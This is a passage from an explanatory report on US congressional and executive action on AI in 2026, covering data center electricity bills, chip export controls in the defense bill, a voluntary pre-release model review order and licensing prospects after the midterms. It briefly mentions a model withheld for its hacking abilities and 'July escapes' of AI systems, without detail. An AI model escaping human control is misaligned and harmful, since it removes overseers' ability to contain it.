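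The bill only directs states to consider adopting federal standards for very large electricity users, so a state could consider them and decline. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) pointed out that Evans and his Democratic partner, Kathy Castor of Florida, were both in competitive races, as were many of the Republican cosponsors. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) reported that the consulting firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

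Even this bill stalled in the Senate. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican whose opponent was attacking him over data centers, had introduced a companion bill, S.5028, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. But it needed the support of the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, whose chair, Mike Lee of Utah, had said he didn't have data-center legislation "identified as a priority". E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reports that remark, along with Senator Kevin Cramer's view that recent action by federal energy regulators gave Congress a "breather".

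If one committee chair's lack of interest can hold up a bill that 417 House members voted for, it can easily stop S.2938. This is the best evidence that the committee system affects a bill's chances regardless of what the bill contains.

Supporters of the chip bills got around the committee problem by attaching them to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The GAIN AI Act still failed in 2025. In 2026 Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act and got it into the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and other chip measures. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

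By Faisal's account, Scott's was the last approval needed to add three bills to the final text:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers.
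- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

Three developments since 2025 had made the bills easier to accept, though it is impossible to say which mattered most. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared to have stopped fighting the measures, since Banks complained that he was "now" for them. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose. Huang also acknowledged at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

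These bills put much heavier duties on chip sellers than most proposals described as AI licensing do, but none would require an American developer to get permission to train a model in the United States. They have supporters as politically different as Banks and Elizabeth Warren because they target China. To pass a domestic license, the same members would have to restrict companies in their own states.

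### After Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Warner told Raw Story that he wasn't sure every AI company would have been as responsible about the timing. For the first time since 2023, senior officials of both parties were discussing what the government should do before a frontier model was released.

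The White House appeared for a time to be considering a requirement that companies share models with the government before release. Parts of the industry and of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft order then proposed voluntary sharing, with a 90-day review. Trump abandoned that draft in May and signed a version with a 30-day review on June 2, Tom's Hardware reported. Under the order, the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the government's cybersecurity agency would write a classified test to decide which models the order covered.

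PPC Land described Trump's framework as closely mirroring the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, but the framework is voluntary, whereas Biden's order was binding. CSIS concluded that worry about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach".

A clause in the order, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, says that nothing in its section authorizes mandatory licensing. This limits what agencies can do under the order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but the clause clearly suggested to members that the president might veto it. The order's opening, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says that the country leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

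Mythos led to testing for practical reasons as well. Officials were worried about hacking, which the NSA already knew how to test for. The model was also already finished, so they naturally thought about its release rather than the training run that had produced it. The president could set up voluntary tests in weeks without Congress, whereas a license needed a statute. The July escapes strengthened the case for acting earlier, during training and internal testing, but by then Obernolte, Trahan and Warner had already built their bills around audits, emergency orders and access for the NSA.

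Congress then ran out of time before the election. In mid-September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess that would last until early November, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported. They conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI but argued that Congress had to act anyway. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election, but Congress didn't pass it.

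### The midterms and the end of the 119th Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control on January 3, 2027. The current Congress ends that day, and S.2938, S.4214, S.5061, the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill will lapse unless they pass first. If the Senate hasn't acted by then, the Ratepayer Protection Act will also lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the House, where it received 417 votes. Executive Order 14409 and the November export rule will stay in force because neither depends on a bill.

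In early December, the defense bill was the only likely way for a major AI measure to pass before the deadline. Faisal reported that leaders expected to release its text, including the three chip bills, within days. There was no sign that they would add a license for developers. Until both chambers vote and Trump signs, the chip bills could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was.

The new Senate majority is already arguing about its AI agenda because Van Hollen is challenging Schumer for majority leader. In a November 19 letter to both men, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked for a plan on the first day, including support for outside evaluation of AI systems, and suggested a select committee on AI (Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the party to consider banning AI that improves itself without human control. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated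 Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

Van Hollen replied with his own plan, which includes a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and liability for developers, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Neither Hickenlooper's letter nor Giella's account of Van Hollen's plan mentions a license.

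A select committee might get around uninterested chairs, but only if the Senate let it write bills. Otherwise an AI bill would still go to the Commerce Committee. Cruz will no longer chair that committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, would normally take over. In 2026 she published her own framework on catastrophic risks, so a bill like S.2938 should at least have a better chance of a hearing.

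Democrats can do some of what they want without a new law. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that members have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has said that one of them, an inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department, will be swift and wide-ranging. Subpoenas could produce information that the licensing debate has lacked, such as how many customers rent very large clusters and how officials decide that a model is dangerous.

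Passing a licensing law would be much harder. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 supported a licensing bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light regulation, which Cato favors. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, also predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms, though the elections could bring a federal standard.

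Democrats could attach a licensing requirement to a defense or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. House and Senate negotiators would then have to keep it in the final text, and a Banks provision aimed at China failed at that stage in 2025. Trump's term runs until January 20, 2029, 17 days after the new Congress ends, so Democrats would face the same president throughout.
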